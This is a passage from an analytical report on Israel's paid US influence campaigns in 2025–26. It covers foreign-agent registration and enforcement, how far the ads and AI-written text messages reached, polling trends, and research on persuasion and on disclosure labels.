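A chief strategy officer presumably has a say in company policy, and the statute does not limit the condition to editorial decisions. Salem could reply that its chief executive and board make policy and that Parscale only advises them. Even if that argument failed, Salem would have to register only if it had also acted at the request of Israel or Clock Tower X. Salem says it does not pay hosts for specific statements about Israel, which is relevant to whether it acted on request, but internal instructions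 would be better evidence.

Whether Matthew Gorman had a conflict to disclose on NBC is less clear than critics have suggested. Targeted Communications Global told the department in December 2025 that his role as a consultant on the Israeli account had ended on 29 August, the day the firm registered. That date may be a clerical error, but if it is correct, he had no continuing work for Israel to disclose to viewers that autumn.

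### Enforcement since 2025

A wilful violation of FARA can bring five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, while a labelling offence carries at most six months and $5,000. In a February 2025 memo quoted in Mondaq's *Is the Bondi Memorandum Dead?*, Attorney General Pam Bondi restricted criminal charges under FARA to "conduct similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She also closed the Foreign Influence Task Force and told the FARA unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and guidance. The statutory duties did not change, but a publicist who ignored them had much less reason to fear prosecution.

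Lawyers disagree about how far that is still true. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026) describes 2025 as a year of weaker enforcement, while Mondaq's article argues that a later order by Trump revived it. Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement* cites the prosecution of David Rivera, a former congressman accused of taking millions of dollars to lobby secretly for Venezuelan interests. A Miami jury convicted him in May 2026, according to FARA.us, a specialist legal site. But prosecutors charged Rivera in 2022, long before the memo, and secret lobbying on that scale has little in common with an unlabelled advertisement.

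On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department publicly reminded unregistered foreign agents that they could face civil and criminal penalties. Aaron and Hickey (2026) treat the statement as unusual in *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*. The passage quoted in Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) warns against "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding" but mentions no country. The statement came two months after the Journal and Time articles, but nothing in the quoted passage connects it to them.

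### Proposed rules and bills

The Justice Department proposed new FARA regulations in January 2025. In August 2026 it said it was considering a final version with many of the proposals, including clearer instructions for labelling digital media, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). Those instructions could settle how to fit the notice on a banner or a short post. The department gave no date, and the latest articles on FARA.us in November did not include an announcement of a final rule.

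The last action on Luna's bill was its referral to the House Judiciary Committee on 27 August, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10166* (2026), and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Jewish Insider's *Bipartisan group introduces bill to make influencers register under FARA* (2026) attributed the bill to suspicion of Israeli, Qatari, Turkish and Ukrainian influence, so the Israeli contracts were at most one of its causes. A Senate committee has approved the PAID OFF Act, a FARA reform led by Senator Cornyn, but that bill targets hostile governments.

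No federal investigation of Israel's media contracts appears to be public. ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations* lists congressional inquiries, including several into groups with alleged links to China. The FARA unit keeps its investigations confidential and gives no updates to people who send it information, so the Quincy Institute and Public Citizen may not know whether it has acted on their complaint.

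## Whether the campaign changed opinions

Nobody has published evidence that Israel's spending improved or worsened Americans' opinions of Israel. Most of the available figures are spending amounts from contracts and filings, counts of views and impressions from platforms, and contractors' reports of responses, such as replies to a text message. Measuring persuasion requires a comparison with people who did not receive the messages. Starboard's trial might include such a comparison, but it runs until February 2027.

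### How far the messages reached

"Freedom Not Terror", the video campaign that Targeted Communications oversaw in late 2025, had the largest view count. Responsible Statecraft put its YouTube total at more than 224 million views. If the average viewer saw ten of the advertisements, the campaign reached only about 22 million people, some of whom may have lived outside the United States. Israel also seems to have paid Google to show the videos, so the total reflects Israeli ad spending more than public interest.

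Clock Tower X promised 50 million paid impressions a month in its first contract, Shaw reported. At the agreed price, those would have cost at most $100,000, a fifteenth of Israel's monthly payment. The rest had to cover videos, websites, staff and profit, unless the firm bought far more advertising than it had promised.

The target of 50 million impressions a month was also small for a national campaign. The contract's main audience was Generation Z, which includes roughly 70 million Americans. If every impression had gone to them, each person would have seen an advertisement less than once a month on average. At the same price, the full monthly fee would have bought 750 million impressions, or more than ten per person. Clock Tower X does not appear to have published the number of impressions it delivered.

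Estimates for the text messages are even less certain. Calcalist's *Israel's new influence campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion* put the recipients in the millions, while The Jerusalem Post wrote of thousands, although both were summarising the same Wall Street Journal investigation. SparkFire, whose software writes the messages, says it can reach millions of people, but that doesn't establish how many it texted. The firm received about $6 million, which is $3 a person if it texted two million people and $600 a person if it texted ten thousand.

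### What the contractors report

SparkFire advertises a 45% "conversion rate". The Intercept took this to suggest that the messages had persuaded almost half of their recipients, but its article does not explain how the figure was calculated, and SparkFire did not reply to its questions. The figure may come from SparkFire's work for other clients rather than the Israeli campaign.

In marketing, a conversion is whatever action the client wants, such as a reply, a click or a signature. The conversion rate also depends on whom the company counts. Suppose it texts a million people, 20,000 reply, and 9,000 of those click a link. The company can truthfully report a conversion rate of 45%, although fewer than 1% of the people it texted clicked the link and perhaps nobody changed their mind.

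One recipient, whom Responsible Statecraft calls Jessica, describes her views as America First and sceptical of the US relationship with Israel. She exchanged messages for three days with "John", who argued that the relationship rests on "mutual benefit and shared interests". A company that counted replies could record her as a success even if her opinion of Israel had not changed.

Ordinary national polls are not precise enough to check SparkFire's claim. If the company had texted two million people and won over 45% of them, that would be 900,000 people, or about a third of one percent of American adults.

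According to The Jerusalem Post, Parscale told the Journal that the texting software was meant to find out what worried Americans most about Israel, answer those worries and report the responses to the Israeli government. Israel should therefore have a large collection of replies, which would help it write better messages. But people who answer a stranger's text about Israel are an unusual group, so their replies cannot show what everyone else thought.

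Parscale's team has released no data on its websites for chatbots. Even good data would show only that a chatbot cited a page, not that the user believed it.

Some Israeli officials admit that they have the same difficulty. According to the Quincy Institute, Avi Cohen-Scali, the director-general of the Ministry for Diaspora Affairs, has said he is "unsure how success" is measured in influence work, so he relies on impressions. Eran Shayovich, who runs the foreign ministry's programme, wrote in December 2025 that it had launched "quite a few successful pilots", which had led to a 30% increase in its budget. The increase shows that the pilots impressed the people who approved it, but it doesn't show whether the pilots changed opinions.

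Israel has some of the data it would need to judge whether the campaign changed opinions. In July 2025 the foreign ministry commissioned a poll from Stagwell, which found that 66% of Americans believed Israel had killed mostly civilians in Gaza. Repeating the question would show whether that belief had spread, though Stagwell would then be assessing a campaign its subsidiaries worked on. Google also offers large advertisers surveys that compare people who saw an advertisement with people randomly chosen not to see it. If Israel ordered one for "Freedom Not Terror", it may have unreleased data on whether the advertisement changed viewers' opinions.

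### The national trend

Opinion of Israel worsened in every major poll that spans the campaign.

| Poll | Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Sympathise more with Israelis | 46%, early 2025 | 36%, February 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | Unfavourable view of Israel | 53%, spring 2025 | 60%, March 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | Unfavourable view of the Israeli government | 59%, autumn 2025 | 62%, May 2026 |
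| Pew Research Center | Unfavourable view of the Israeli people | 38%, autumn 2025 | 42%, May 2026 |
| Chicago Council | Average rating out of 100 | 58, in 2022 | 44, in 2026 |
| Reagan Institute | Consider Israel an ally | 66%, November 2025 | 58%, November 2026 |

Gallup's *Israelis No Longer Ahead in Americans' Middle East Sympathies* reported that 41% of Americans sympathised more with the Palestinians, a five-point lead over the Israelis that was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the Israelis had led by 13 points. Smeltz and El Baz (2026), in *American Favorability of Israel Drops to Record Low*, found that Americans' feelings towards Israel were the coolest since the Chicago Council began asking in 1978. For the first time, more than half of respondents wanted to reduce or end US military aid to Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy*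 has the newest figures, from a survey taken just after the midterm elections.

Not all of this decline happened while the contractors were at work. Pew Research Center measured its seven-point rise from the spring of 2025, about six months before Parscale registered, so part of the rise may have come before his campaign. Its separate question about the Israeli government fits the dates better. Pew Research Center published the 59% figure on 3 October 2025, about two weeks after Parscale registered, and the next survey found 62%. (The Jerusalem Post's figure of 69% for that survey is a mistake.)

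Unfavourable views of the Israeli government rose by eight points in the about year and a half between Pew's 2024 and 2025 surveys, and by three points in the roughly eight months between the 2025 survey and the next. The monthly pace was nearly the same in both periods, so the smaller second rise is little evidence that Israel's campaign slowed the trend.

### Why a fall does not prove failure

National polls have the same weakness as a before-and-after survey of Starboard's audience, because neither shows how opinion would have changed without the campaign. Israel's standing might have fallen further without it, or not as far.

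Americans had many reasons besides the campaign to change their minds. Smeltz and El Baz attribute the fall to the wars in Gaza and Iran. This is plausible, but both their explanation and the argument that the campaign failed are inferred from timing. In June 2026, Quinnipiac University found that a record 48% of voters thought the United States was too supportive of Israel and 60% thought the intervention in Iran had not been worth it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Record number of US voters think country is too supportive of Israel*.

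The Iran war cannot fully explain why the Israelis lost their lead in Gallup's survey, which JNS says ran from 2 to 16 February 2026, before that war began. They lost it even though a ceasefire had been in place in Gaza since October and Israel's contractors had been working for about five months. Gallup also says the lead began to narrow in 2019, long before the wars in Gaza and Iran.

In the Reagan Institute's survey, the share of Americans who consider Israel an ally fell by eight points over twelve months. Over the same period, the share fell by eight points for Britain, eleven for Canada, seven for Japan, eight for Poland and ten for Ukraine. Americans seem to have become less attached to allies in general, and Israel's decline was no larger than the average for the other five.

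Other countries are a poor guide to how American opinion of Israel would have changed without the campaign, since each had its own troubles with Washington. Comparing Israel with them would therefore give an Israeli official only weak evidence that the campaign had offset the damage from an unpopular war. In the same survey, the share of Americans who named Israel as the greatest threat to the United States rose from 2% to 5%.

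### What experiments on persuasion suggest

Randomised experiments on other campaigns can separate a campaign's effects from those of outside events. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks. About 37,000 people took part on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on how people rated the candidates or whether they voted.

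*The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) describes 59 experiments with 34,000 people and 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, watching an advertisement changed people's voting intentions by only 0.7 percentage points.

If Israel's videos worked as well as political advertising usually does and reached 50 million American adults, they would have won over about 350,000 people. A contractor could fairly call that a success, but it would have moved the national figure by only about an eighth of a percentage point, too little for Pew or Gallup polls to detect.

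The comparison is rough. Views of Israel may be easier to change than views of a presidential candidate because many people have thought less about Israel, or they may be harder to change after two years of images from Gaza. Participants in those experiments also answered soon after watching, when the effect was probably strongest.

Conversations with AI systems seem to persuade people more than videos do, so SparkFire's texts may be the most effective part of the campaign. The security researcher Olejnik describes experiments around the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which short conversations with an AI arguing for a candidate had larger effects than video advertisements typically do. *The Impact*, a political marketing newsletter from MFStrategies, reports shifts of up to 10 points, and of 25 points for models that researchers had optimised to persuade.

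Those numbers probably overstate the effect of a text from a stranger. Volunteers in an experiment have agreed to the conversation, whereas most people who receive an unexpected message about Israel can delete it. Olejnik also writes that personalising the messages made little difference and that AI systems persuaded less when researchers told them to avoid factual claims. SparkFire's main selling point is personalisation, but if the election experiments are a good guide, its results depend more on whether its software has good evidence to present.

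### When people learn who paid

Experiments with Russian state media are the closest available evidence on whether disclosure weakens a foreign government's message. In Carter and Carter's *Questioning More* (2021), Americans read or watched material from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The material raised their support for the United States withdrawing from its role as a cooperative global leader by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the effect persisted when participants were told that the Russian government financed RT.

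*State Media Warning Labels Can Counteract the Effects of Foreign Misinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) reports a more hopeful result for labels. In an experiment with RT videos on YouTube, a label identifying the channel's link to the Russian state could reduce the effect of false claims about elections, but only if it was too prominent to miss.

Clock Tower X's websites carry the notice about Israel at the bottom of the page. Many visitors will never scroll that far, and someone who reads a chatbot's summary of the page is even less likely to see it. If the notice can make readers more cautious, its position prevents most of that effect.

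Neither experiment tested an ally's messages. Learning that Israel had paid for a video might not bother conservatives who like Israel, but it might greatly bother those who already suspect foreign influence, particularly if the message had come from an organisation called Friends for Peace. An experiment could test this by showing the same Clock Tower X video to two randomly assigned groups and telling only one of them who paid for it.

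### How officials, contractors and critics judge it

An Israeli official complained to Time that things had "only gotten worse" under Parscale, Ynet reported. Opinion did worsen, but the polls cannot establish the official's inference that Parscale had failed. Shayovich wrote in December 2025 that nine months was too short a time to change public opinion fundamentally. Israel then tripled Clock Tower X's monthly fee from April 2026, either because officials were satisfied with the first results or because the polls alarmed them.

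Mark Penn, the chief executive of Stagwell, has been more optimistic about winning back confused or misinformed young people, but Israel has paid his companies millions of dollars for this work. Polls since his December 2025 interview show no recovery in support for Israel, although it could have won back some of the confused while losing others.

The Quincy Institute concludes that Israel's new methods have been "insufficient" to stop the loss of support, but warns against underestimating them. The conclusion is sound, because it claims only that the campaign did not outweigh everything else. The warning is less well supported. The institute cites Israel's "commanding record of shaping American public opinion", but much of the record it describes consists of lobbying Congress and funding candidates, and success at those is little evidence that text messages and YouTube videos change minds.

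Several people the institute quoted believe that no campaign could have worked. Nicholas Cull, who studies public diplomacy at the University of Southern California, said that "all the money in the world won't help if the policy is wrong". Stephen Walt, a Harvard professor and longtime critic of the Israel lobby, thinks more publicity could backfire, because audiences learn to distrust a government with a reputation for spin. Netanyahu, by contrast, told CBS in May 2026 that Americans had turned against Israel because of "falsifications and vilifications", which implies that better publicity should help.

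The evidence fits Cull's view better than Netanyahu's, but it is not conclusive. American support for Israel fell during both wars while Israel spent record sums on its image. Pew found that Americans' opinion of the Palestinian people barely changed, though it should have improved if propaganda had been winning Americans over to the Palestinian side. A defender of the campaign could reply that Israel spent the money after people had formed their views of the Gaza war.

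Israel has had more visible success when it asked existing supporters to act. In 2024, amid a campaign to exclude the country from the Eurovision Song Contest, it spent more than $800,000 promoting its contestant, Eden Golan, who came second in the public vote. A motivated minority can produce a strong result in that vote because each person can vote many times. The pastors' trips and the posts by friendly influencers may likewise make existing supporters more vocal without adding new ones.

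The campaign has also caused a political backlash on the right. JD Vance made his charge on Joe Rogan's podcast, whose large audience includes many of the young conservatives Israel wanted to reach. When Trump made a deal with Iran, his ally Alex Bruesewitz warned that many influencers "are paid by nations and companies eager to prolong the war", according to The Daily Beast, and the streamer Graham Allen added, "These grifters must be exposed!" KQ2, a Missouri television station, reported that one group of pro-Trump influencers called for federal investigations into the finances of rivals who supported the war.

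Neither Bruesewitz nor Allen named Israel in the posts The Daily Beast quoted, and such suspicion falls on unpaid supporters of Israel as well as paid ones. An influencer who sincerely opposes a deal with Iran now has to persuade followers that nobody paid for that opinion. The polls published so far do not measure how much this suspicion has hurt Israel. KQ2 also noted that a large majority of Republican voters backed the war, so the suspected influencers were closer to the party's voters on that question than their accusers were.
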